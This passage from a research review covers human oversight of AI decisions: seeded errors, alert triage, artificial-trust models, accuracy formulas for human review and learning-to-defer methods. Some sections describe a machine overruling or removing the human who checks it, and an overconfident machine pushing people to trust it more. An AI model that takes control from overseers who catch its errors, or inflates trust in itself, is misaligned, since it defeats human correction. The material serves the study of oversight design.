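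The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors are planted. In the experiment with 36 programmers, the catch rate varied widely between defects, so a hospital that planted obvious errors could greatly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. Someone with expertise has to create realistic errors, and the software must remove every one before it affects a patient's care.

Reviewers who expect more errors may also start rejecting correct readings. If they wrongly changed 1% more of the 990 correct readings, they would introduce about 10 new errors while catching 2 more of the existing ones. The hospital should therefore measure the keep rate too, for example by having a second expert examine a sample of the readings that reviewers changed.

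The evidence for planting errors is promising but indirect. It comes from the earlier experiments on rare targets and on varying reliability, and neither shows that the method would help a radiologist who knows most of the errors are planted.

### Fewer requests, and monitoring across many cases

Sending people fewer requests is meant to leave them enough time and attention to examine the ones that matter. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them, or about 3,000. The teams also reported that 83% of alerts were false alarms. An intensive care nurse may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day.

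Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that would decide what to show an operator based on how risky an alert is and how busy the operator is likely to be. It would estimate workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. During a busy period, the system would handle low-value alerts itself and, for other alerts, show the operator only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning. The system would show more alerts when the submarine's communications were open to attack.

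Nobody has yet tested whether the system would improve operators' decisions. Its main danger is that it could hide a real attack. Operators might also assume that it has already dealt with anything important. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose recording every hidden alert for later audit and regularly requiring operators to review a sample of cases in full.

Some failures are hard to detect by examining a single case, however carefully. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish correcting individual outputs from "systemic oversight", in which people monitor an AI's performance over many cases and can retrain or redesign it. They add another layer, in which compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. All of this requires an organisation to give someone the job, the time and the authority to act.

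An organisation can detect problems that a single physician cannot, such as the faulty update in the stethoscope example. A physician who sees 1,000 patients a year might notice that correct warnings of valve disease had fallen from 18 to 10, but this could easily be due to chance. A group of hospitals with 20,000 patients would see a fall from 360 to 200, which is far too large to be due to chance.

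Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions, because physicians treat patients under time pressure and see too little of the overall pattern. But monitoring depends on good records of what happened to patients, and a fall in detected disease could mean that the patients have changed rather than the software. By the time hospitals noticed the fall, the software would already have missed disease in many patients, so monitoring across cases cannot replace a check that protects the next patient.

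### Evidence from professionals and from the laboratory

The traffic-light nudge has the most direct support from a trial with professionals, because it improved physicians' reasoning when some of the advice was wrong. It still needs a larger trial, preferably one that tests the light separately from the general accuracy figure. Step-by-step explanations improved radiologists' accuracy compared with having no AI, but the evidence that they help people reject wrong advice is weak. Having physicians answer first showed no clear benefit in either the heart-sound study or the trial with written cases.

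The evidence for cognitive forcing and for explanations that are easy to check comes mainly from laboratory tasks involving meals and mazes. The evidence for confidence scores on their own, handing tasks back and planting errors also comes from laboratories, and much of it is indirect. The case for sending fewer requests and monitoring across many cases rests more on reasoning about workload and sample sizes than on trials. Even the trials with physicians and radiologists used written cases, images or recordings, so none shows that a measure keeps people engaged through months of work with real patients.

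## Artificial trust: how a machine judges its human partner

Most measures for keeping people engaged treat every reviewer alike, whether alert or exhausted. A machine that shares a task with someone could adapt to them if it estimated what they can do and what they will actually do. Researchers call this estimate artificial trust.

The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates why a machine needs to assess its human partner. Uber had delayed the car's emergency braking and relied on the operator to step in, which in effect gave the car a fixed, high level of artificial trust in whoever sat behind the wheel. Software that tracked the operator's gaze might have sounded an alarm earlier, or braked without waiting for the operator to act.

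A machine can also use artificial trust to divide up work. In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) imagines a robot that finds a victim in the rubble of a disaster and has to choose which human teammate to ask for help, based on their strength, speed and motivation. Artificial trust matters even when the machine only gives advice, because a warning doesn't help a driver who ignores it.

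### Cues and hidden qualities

A machine cannot observe a person's skill or honesty directly. In their chapter of *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*, Centeio Jorge and colleagues describe how it might infer such qualities from cues it can observe, such as judging driving skill from how someone brakes. They use two terms from earlier research, calling the observable cues manifesta and the inner qualities krypta.

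*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of evidence a car could use to judge its driver. Speed, braking and distance from other vehicles are evidence of the driver's ability. Getting distracted, or ignoring an instruction after seeing it on the panel, is evidence of low willingness. The car could also use the driver's reputation, such as reported accidents. But one cue can have several causes. A driver who ignores an instruction may be distracted, may distrust the car, or may have seen a closed road that is missing from the car's map.

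The chapter's main example of krypta is the ability-benevolence-integrity model, which Mayer and colleagues developed for workplaces. Ability is the set of skills that matter for the task. Benevolence is how much the person wants to do good to whoever relies on them, apart from self-interest. Integrity is whether the person follows principles that the other party finds acceptable.

Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply when a machine judges a person. It isn't clear what it would mean for a driver to wish a car well. The 2021 paper defines integrity as the similarity between the person's values and the machine's, so a driver's integrity score would depend on the values the manufacturer programmed into the car.

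A machine has nothing to lose, so it cannot be vulnerable in the way that Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires. Artificial trust is only a "belief" in the technical sense: information about the world that a program holds and can change. Centeio Jorge notes that some researchers reject the word "trust" here and prefer terms such as "expectation" or "reliability".

Benevolence and integrity take time to judge, and some teams exist for only a few hours. People in such teams rely on swift trust, which they form quickly from surface cues, second-hand information and their general readiness to trust. They then adjust it as they work together. A rescue robot might similarly base its initial trust in a stranger on the person's uniform or reported training.

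A low trust score for a stranger can be misleading, though. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes distrust, the belief that someone may not act in one's interest, from an absence of trust, when one doesn't know. A single number cannot separate the two, so the machine would also need to record how much evidence it has.

### A formula for artificial trust

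Centeio Jorge and colleagues define the trust of *x* in *y*, for a task *τ* in a team setting *E*, as *x*'s belief about *y*'s trustworthiness:

*T*(*x*, *y*, *τ*, *E*) = *B*ₓ(trustworthiness of *y* towards *x*, for *τ* in *E*)

This covers natural trust, where *x* is a person, and artificial trust, where *x* is a machine. Trustworthiness is "towards *x*" because the same person may be more helpful to one partner than to another. When a machine *a* judges a human *h* by the three qualities, the formula becomes a weighted sum:

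*T*(*a*, *h*, *τ*, *E*) = *w*₁ × ability + *w*₂ × benevolence + *w*₃ × integrity

The machine estimates each quality, and the weights depend on the task and the team. The chapter lists features of the context that should affect the weights, but does not give the weights values. It illustrates these features with urban search and rescue and factory assembly lines, which typically differ as follows.

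| Feature | Urban search and rescue | Assembly line |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A mistake can cost a life | Most mistakes do limited damage |
| Time | Minutes can matter | The work has a steady pace |
| Planning | People improvise much of the work | Managers plan the work from start to end |
| Team lifespan | Strangers may join for one mission | The same people work together for months |
| Roles | Someone may have to decide whom to save first | Each worker has a defined task |
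| Qualities that matter most | Ability and integrity | Ability |

Interdependence, meaning how much teammates' tasks depend on one another, can also change what a machine should do. A robot that cannot lift a beam alone may have to rely on someone it would otherwise not choose. Communication affects which cues the machine receives. If a remote teammate sends only their position, the robot has little evidence of their honesty.

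These comparisons are mostly informed guesses, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest a mismatch between what a machine needs to know about people and how long it has to observe them. Integrity matters most in a rescue, where someone may have to make moral decisions, but a team of strangers has little time to judge it. A machine on an assembly line could observe the same people for months, but may need to know little beyond their ability.

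### One person, two scores

Suppose a machine rates a person 0.9 for ability, 0.6 for benevolence and 0.4 for integrity. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weights for ability, benevolence and integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.82 |
| Search and rescue | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.62 |

Both rows describe the same person, and only the weights differ. In practice the ability estimate would change too, because someone who is quick at fitting parts may be poor at carrying victims. If their ability at rescue work were 0.5, their rescue score would fall to 0.46.

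Poor evidence about the person also affects the rescue score more than the assembly line score. If the machine has observed the person for ten minutes, their true integrity might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The rescue score for someone with an ability of 0.9 could then range from 0.47 to 0.77, while their assembly line score would only range from 0.79 to 0.85.

A more basic flaw of the weighted sum is that a high score for one quality can make up for the complete lack of another. Someone with no ability but perfect benevolence and integrity would score 0.60 for the rescue, almost as much as the capable person in the table. A designer could avoid this by requiring a minimum score for each quality, or by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. The chapter acknowledges that a more complex structure may be needed.

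### Acting on the estimate

Assessing how far to trust someone is a separate step from deciding whether to rely on them. The decision also depends on the risks of relying on them and of not relying on them, and not relying on them is sometimes riskier.

Suppose the robot in the rubble estimates that a nearby volunteer has a 60% chance of getting the victim out alive, and that a firefighter has a 95% chance. If the victim is stable, the robot should wait for the firefighter. But if the firefighter is 20 minutes away and the victim has only a 50% chance of surviving the wait, waiting gives a 47.5% chance of rescue. The robot should then ask the volunteer, even though its estimate of the volunteer has not changed.

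*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers also have to choose what the machine should aim for, since the division of work that gives the best performance may not be the one that carries the least risk or satisfies people most. The machine's estimate of its human partner determines neither this goal nor the threshold below which the machine offers help or gives the task to another person, so someone has to set both.

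### A car with two possible drivers

The chapter's main example is a car that either a person or a machine can drive. Normally the person drives, following the machine's instructions, and the machine takes over when it detects a dangerous situation. The machine therefore needs to estimate whether the driver will handle it safely.

Suppose the driver is about to change lanes in fog, and the machine detects a car alongside and tells the driver to stay in lane. Whether the driver does so depends partly on whether they trust the machine. To judge the driver, the machine must therefore estimate how much the driver trusts it. This estimate is a nested belief, or a belief about a belief.

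Suppose the driver can carry out the instruction safely 98% of the time, and the machine estimates a 90% chance that they will follow it. The chance that the driver follows the instruction safely is then about 88%. After several false warnings, the machine might estimate only a 50% chance of compliance, which lowers the combined chance to 49%. Its artificial trust has fallen by almost half, although the driver's skill is unchanged and the machine's own errors caused the drop.

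The machine also needs to estimate its own trustworthiness, or it may try to win the trust of a driver who is right to doubt it. If its instructions are good but the driver doubts them, it can explain its reasons, and the driver may come to trust it more. If its instructions are often wrong, it should give fewer or better ones.

### Conditions for over- and undertrust

The chapter also gives two conditions, numbered 4.6 and 4.7, for trust that is too high or too low. Leaving out the task and team setting, and writing *TW*ₐ for the machine's trustworthiness towards the human, they are:

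*B*ₕ(*TW*ₐ) > *B*ₐ(*TW*ₐ) → *T*(*a*, *h*) ↑

*B*ₕ(*TW*ₐ) < *B*ₐ(*TW*ₐ) → *T*(*a*, *h*) ↓

An upward arrow means overtrust and a downward arrow means undertrust. The left-hand sides compare the human's estimate of the machine with the machine's estimate of itself, so they concern the human's trust in the machine. The chapter defines this as *T*(*h*, *a*) and the machine's trust in the human as *T*(*a*, *h*). The conditions also appear under the heading "Calibrating natural trust", so the label *T*(*a*, *h*) is almost certainly a mistake for *T*(*h*, *a*).

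The 2021 paper's conditions used the label *T*(*a*, *h*) and compared the machine's estimate of itself with its estimate of the human. The chapter changed the comparison but kept the label, which may explain the slip. The older comparison also had a problem, because a car may correctly rate itself a better driver than the person without either trusting the other too much.

Even with the right label, the conditions compare the human's trust with the machine's estimate of its own trustworthiness, not with its actual trustworthiness. Suppose a car's instructions are right 60% of the time, the car estimates 90%, and the driver expects 60%. The driver's trust matches the car's actual accuracy, but the second condition would count it as undertrust.

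The dissertation replaces both conditions with the goal that the machine should act to minimise the gap between its estimate of the human's trust in it and its estimate of its own trustworthiness. This removes the labelling problem and allows for the fact that a machine can only estimate a driver's trust. But the overconfident car would still act to raise the driver's trust from 60% to 90%. The goal is therefore safe only if the machine estimates its own accuracy correctly, which the dissertation requires separately. The AI in the heart-sound study would not have met this requirement, because its advertised accuracy was far too high.

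### Tests with people

Researchers have proposed several ways for a machine to compute krypta from manifesta, including probabilistic models and programs that learn to predict other agents' behaviour. In 2024, Centeio Jorge and colleagues reported that nobody had successfully tested any of these methods by using them to estimate people's trustworthiness during live interaction.

Such a test is hard to design because no one has an independent measure of a person's trustworthiness. In *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023) warn that researchers who define trustworthiness, choose the cues and design the task may confirm their own assumptions. They suggest comparing the results of a machine's decisions with those of simple alternatives, such as always trusting people, never trusting them, or choosing at random.

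The dissertation includes an experiment to find cues a machine could use to judge its human partner. Fifty-four people spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated online supermarket for two simple artificial agents. They could help either agent, give up on a request, or falsely claim to have fetched the product. The experimenters treated speed as a cue to ability, favouring one agent as a cue to benevolence, and lying or giving up as cues to low integrity.

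Participants' ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated with the share of one agent's requests that they fulfilled (*r* = 0.46). Self-rated benevolence correlated less strongly with favouring that agent (*r* = 0.29), and the correlations for ability and integrity were about 0.2 or weaker. Hardly anyone lied or gave up, so the experiment could not properly test the cues to integrity.

The share of requests fulfilled is also a doubtful measure of trustworthiness, because both agents made requests at the same time and helping one counted as refusing the other. A person who divided their help equally and never failed would have fulfilled only about half of each agent's requests.

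Many participants were mainly trying to save effort. Of the 50 people who answered a question about their goals, about half said they had chosen products that were close by. Some said they did not see the agents as teammates. Centeio Jorge concluded that ability, benevolence and integrity may not be the best qualities for a machine to estimate in such short tasks. Later chapters of the dissertation use competence (whether the person can do the task) and willingness (whether they will).

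### Capability and willingness

Azevedo-Sá and colleagues, who introduced the term "artificial trust" in 2021, focused on capability. According to the dissertation, their model and a later one by Ali and colleagues compare what each team member can do with what each task requires to decide who should do what. If a task requires lifting 30 kilograms, for example, the machine would favour a person it has observed lifting 40.

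Capability is easier to test than benevolence, because the machine can check its prediction against success or failure. Capability models are therefore the more practical starting point for urgent work. But they can fail when a capable person does not want to do the task or has stopped paying attention.

The dissertation reports a test of whether willingness should count too. Seventy-two people took part in a simulated rescue with two virtual robots, one after the other. One robot divided the work according to which tasks people had said they were willing to do, and the other divided the effort equally. Half the participants could change the plan before the mission started.

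People preferred the robot that considered their wishes, but this had no significant effect on how much they trusted it or how well they thought the team worked together. They wanted a robot to consider their willingness mainly when the work was not critical. People who could change the plan performed better. The missions lasted at most five minutes, so the study could not show whether people lose motivation after months of unwelcome tasks.

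The robots in this study used what people had told them about their willingness and did not try to infer it from behaviour. The results therefore concern how a machine should use such information, and don't show whether it can judge people by watching them. Asking has the advantage that people know what they have disclosed and can correct it. Asking works less well for assessing attention, since a drowsy driver may not realise how drowsy they are.

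### How a low estimate can confirm itself

Artificial trust can change how the human partner behaves. The paper on mutually adaptive teams describes a loop in which the machine's estimate of the person affects how it divides the work. The results, and the way the machine explains its decisions, affect the person's trust in the machine. That trust changes how the person behaves, which feeds into the machine's next estimate.

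Assigning tasks according to the machine's estimate of a worker can correct a mistaken estimate or entrench it. Suppose a machine underrates a new worker and gives the difficult tasks to someone else. The worker gets no chance to prove the machine wrong and, as in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", no practice. A year later, the low estimate may have become accurate. The worker may also resent the machine and cooperate less, which would lower the estimate further.

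Centeio Jorge suggests that the machine should sometimes act against its current estimate of its human partner to learn more. In a factory, it could occasionally give the worker a difficult task. Someone could die if it tried this during a rescue, so there the machine would have to learn from training exercises instead.

### Watching, misjudging and overruling people

A machine has to watch people to estimate how attentive or capable they are. A recording that reveals a driver's inattention could prevent a crash, but it could also help an employer decide whom to dismiss. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear that being labelled untrustworthy could lose them a job or a loan. A score for one task in one team is weak evidence about a person in general, so monitoring is easiest to justify when the data are used only for that task and nobody keeps them for long.

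The estimates will also be wrong about some people. A machine that infers willingness from behaviour may misjudge people who have disabilities, communicate unusually or come from a different cultural background. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when a problem is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 drivers is unfit to drive at a given moment, and a car detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of fit drivers. Among 10,000 drivers, it would flag 90 unfit drivers and 495 fit ones, so about 85% of the flagged drivers would be fit.

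That error rate might be acceptable if the car only sounds a chime, but not if it takes over the driving. It would also be hard to count how often the car takes control from a driver who would have coped, because nobody sees what the driver would have done, and the takeover may look like a success.

The most serious objection to artificial trust is that a machine could remove the person who is there to check it. A driver who ignores a wrong instruction can look just like one who carelessly ignores a correct one. If the car treats both as signs of unfitness, it will be quick to take control from drivers who catch its mistakes. Designers can reduce this danger by using evidence that does not depend on whether the driver agrees with the car, such as whether the driver's eyes are on the road.

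Centeio Jorge and colleagues hold that people should be able to intervene when they disagree with the machine's decisions or with its assessment of them. That works when there is time to object, as when a robot proposes a division of work before a mission, but not when a car has one second to brake. If the driver is asleep, few people would want the car to wait for permission. But if the driver is alert and disagrees, the same faulty sensors may have produced both the instruction the driver rejected and the car's low estimate of the driver.

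## When a human check makes decisions better or worse

When a car takes control from an alert driver, it loses a check on its mistakes. But a driver who can overrule the car will sometimes reject correct instructions. Every human check on a machine involves this trade-off, and a short formula shows when the check improves decisions.

### The joint-accuracy formula

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and a reviewer sees each output and can change it. Let *k* be the reviewer's keep rate for correct outputs and *f* their catch rate for wrong ones. (In the checking inequality, *k* stood for the cost of a check.) The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it:

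joint accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × (1 − *k*)

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer fixes an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. For example, a reviewer might keep 98% of correct outputs and catch 40% of wrong ones, about the catch rate of the programmers who reviewed an agent's code.

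| AI alone | AI with this reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4% | +6.4 points |
| 90% | 92.2% | +2.2 points |
| 95% | 95.1% | +0.1 points |
| 99% | 97.4% | −1.6 points |

In 10,000 cases, an AI with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors. The reviewer fixes 200 of them but introduces 190 new ones, so checking all 10,000 cases removes only 10 errors overall. An AI with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 40 and introduces 198, which adds 158 errors overall. Review stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches *f* / (*f* + 1 − *k*), where *f* is the share of errors the reviewer fixes and *k* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer keeps. For this reviewer, that point is 95.2%. To improve on the 99% accurate AI, a reviewer who fixes the same share of errors would have to keep more than 99.6% of its correct outputs.

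The inattentive physician in the opening section kept 85 of 90 correct warnings and caught 2 of 10 misses. The formula gives 0.90 × 0.944 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87%, compared with 90% for the software alone.

The table assumes that reviewers behave the same way however accurate the machine is, but people tend to override a machine less often when it is nearly always right. Their keep rate then rises and their catch rate falls. At the extreme, a reviewer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy.

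### When mistakes differ in cost

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncaught AI error costs *M* and a wrong override costs *V*, the check reduces the expected loss when

(1 − *a*) × *f* × *M* > *a* × (1 − *k*) × *V*

With the 99% accurate AI, the reviewer prevents 40 errors and causes 198, so the check is worthwhile if an uncaught error does at least five times as much harm as a wrong override. Suppose every AI error is a missed valve defect, every wrong override is a needless scan, and a missed defect does as much harm as 20 needless scans. The reviewer then prevents harm equal to 800 needless scans and causes 198 needless scans, so patients are better off even though accuracy falls from 99% to 97.4%.

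A check can also do net harm even when it prevents more errors than it causes. With the 95% accurate AI, the reviewer prevents 200 errors and causes 190, so the harm outweighs the benefit if the average wrong override does 6% more harm than an uncaught error. This could happen if most wrong overrides dismiss correct warnings, because each dismissal leaves a sick patient untreated. A hospital therefore needs separate keep and catch rates for warnings and for all-clears. It should also count the reviewer's time, which the formula leaves out.

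### Errors that people and machines share

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on which errors the AI makes, because people rarely catch an error they would have made themselves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Keep rate | Catch rate | Share of AI errors the clinician had also made |
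|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% | 22% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 63% | 27% |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% | 27% |
| Intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 84% | 49% | 43% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% | 48% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 39% | 54% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% | 67% |

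The catch rate falls almost steadily as the share of errors common to the clinician and the AI rises. Across all seven sets, clinicians caught 75% of the AI's errors when their first answer was right and 12% when it was wrong. In the MRI study, they caught 202 of 223 and 1 of 83, respectively. When a clinician and an AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, so the clinician has no reason to look again.

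On the heart tracings, clinicians were wrong 41% of the time overall and 67% of the time when the AI was wrong. If human and machine errors were independent, these rates would be about the same. A blurred image or an unusual patient can mislead both the clinician and the AI.

Suppose a physician reviewing an AI's decisions catches 75% of the errors they would have avoided alone and 10% of those they would have made too. If they would have made 20% of the AI's errors themselves, they catch 62% of its errors (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10%). If they would have made 60%, they catch 36%. When the AI is 95% accurate and the physician keeps 98% of its correct answers, this larger overlap in errors lowers joint accuracy from 96.2% to 94.9%, slightly below the AI's accuracy alone. A physician who can examine the patient may be a better reviewer than one who sees only the image the AI has read, because the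 extra information makes them less likely to share the AI's errors.

### Better than a person, or better than either

Many trials test only whether people do better with an AI than without it. That is the right comparison when the AI cannot do the job alone. For example, Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which software that marked suspected growths raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software cannot steer the camera, so an endoscopist must still perform the procedure.

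When an AI can do a task alone, a person using it may do better than an unaided person but worse than the AI. Sánchez also reports a trial in which physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both standards to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combined 370 results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

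The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
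|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Both tasks left room for a gain. If their errors were independent, the person or the AI would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People came close to that limit with birds, but with hotel reviews they could not tell which answer was right.

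The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and most critical decisions resemble these tasks. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain that could be due to chance (*g* = 0.19).

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore uses AI agents to keep a meta-analysis up to date. The agents find new experiments with generative AI, extract the results and recalculate the averages. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

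The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the human contribution improved on the AI.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The automated pipeline could also have made errors, although an auditing agent from a different model family checked a sample of 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

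### Learning from results

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

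With feedback, people and AI together had an average *g* of 0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. The average was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense if explanations only help people who can learn which kinds of explanation go with wrong answers.

The evidence is tentative because the 95% interval for the overall difference just includes zero, the figure of 0.30 is based on 24 results, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. In three experiments with more detailed data, people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Following the AI more closely brings the joint performance of person and AI up to the AI's level, but they can exceed that level only if the person recognises the AI's errors.

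Experiments without feedback may also reflect many workplaces accurately, since a physician may never learn that they missed a valve defect. Berger and colleagues' criticism is strongest as advice to employers, who could record outcomes and show them to reviewers.

### Conditions for joint gains

Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly when a combination does better than both of its members. In the simplest case, the final decision always matches the person and the AI when they agree, so only disagreements matter. The combination then needs to meet two conditions:

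- When people override the AI, they are right more often than wrong. The combination then beats the AI.
- When people give way to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong. The combination then beats the person.

Clinicians judging colorectal lesions were right more often than wrong both when they overrode the AI (954 times against 251) and when they gave way to it (827 against 540), so they did better than they would have alone and better than the AI. Radiologists reading knee scans were right more often than wrong when they gave way to the AI (46 times against 21) but not when they overrode it (202 against 238), so they did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI.

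People also sometimes change their answer even when the AI agrees with it. In the spinal X-ray study, they did so correctly 10 times and wrongly 16 times. The full condition also counts these cases, which makes it equivalent to the joint-accuracy inequality for beating the AI, plus a matching one for beating the person.

In four of the seven datasets the combination did worse than the AI alone, and in all four the AI was better than the clinicians. Clinicians in those four datasets who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 74% of the time, and 57% of the answers they kept were wrong. They seem to have overridden the AI too readily. They had given their own answer first, which may have made them reluctant to abandon it. Campagner and colleagues call the result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts fit that explanation badly.

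Arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. If an AI is more accurate than a person on yes-or-no questions, it must be right in most of their disagreements. A person who overrides it without telling its right answers from its wrong ones will usually be wrong. As the AI gets stronger, the person has to be more selective about when to override it.

The conditions help a hospital find out whether its reviewers improve decisions, but they don't show how to make reviewers more selective. The data also come from existing studies, five of which used a simulated AI. In those five, the experimenters determined which cases the AI got wrong, and so how much its errors overlapped with the clinicians'.

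### Learning to defer

A reviewer does the most harm on cases the AI handles better, so an organisation could stop sending those cases to the reviewer. Learning to defer is a method for training a program both to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand to an expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. For a case *x* with true answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the program's answer and *m* the expert's, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the program hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. Training aims to minimise the average of

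(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × [*m* ≠ *y*]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum counts the program's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the cases it hands over. The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the program to get it right. If some mistakes are worse than others, the same idea applies to expected loss, and the case goes to whichever party has the lower one.

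Suppose half of a clinic's patients are adults and half are small children.

| | Adults | Children | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Physician | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Software for adults, physician for children | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Neither the people nor the software has become more accurate, and no one has to judge when one should override the other. But no one checks the adults, so no one catches the errors the software makes with high confidence.

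To learn where to send cases, the program needs past cases that include the information it will receive, the true answer, and the expert's own answer. A hospital might have to pay physicians to diagnose large numbers of old cases unaided, then check their diagnoses against scans or follow-up. If physicians have different strengths, the program may need a separate set of answers from each.

The standard method also assumes that the expert will be as accurate in the future as in those past cases. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning (a measure called specificity). A program trained on their average accuracy would hand them too many cases in the late morning and too few in the early morning.

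They therefore built a program that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, following an exaggerated version of a pattern from a fatigue study. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new program and its simulated radiologist scored 0.84, against 0.79 for the standard method. In a separate test with everyday images, most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern. Feedback on recent answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

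The program learns whether the expert was right only on cases it hands over. If it stops handing cases to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to find out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) goes further, describing a program that keeps learning as experts' accuracy and availability change. In one test, an expert could drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

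Deferral can change how well people perform. A physician whose accuracy was measured on a normal mix of patients may do worse on a day of only difficult ones. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses and weakens the expertise they need to make them, though they do not measure this effect. In the clinic example, if a day of only children lowered the physician's accuracy from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall to 77.5%, which is worse than using the software for everyone.

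People may also read meaning into an AI's lack of an answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding predictions partly prevented the harm from inaccurate advice, but clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment than they did with no AI. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction expressed no opinion. The effect appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before.

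When an AI defers a case to a person, what the person is told also affects how well they decide. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that, in a conservation task, telling people that the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. A program that decides which cases to defer should therefore learn from answers that experts gave under the conditions they will work in, including any message shown with the case.

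### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

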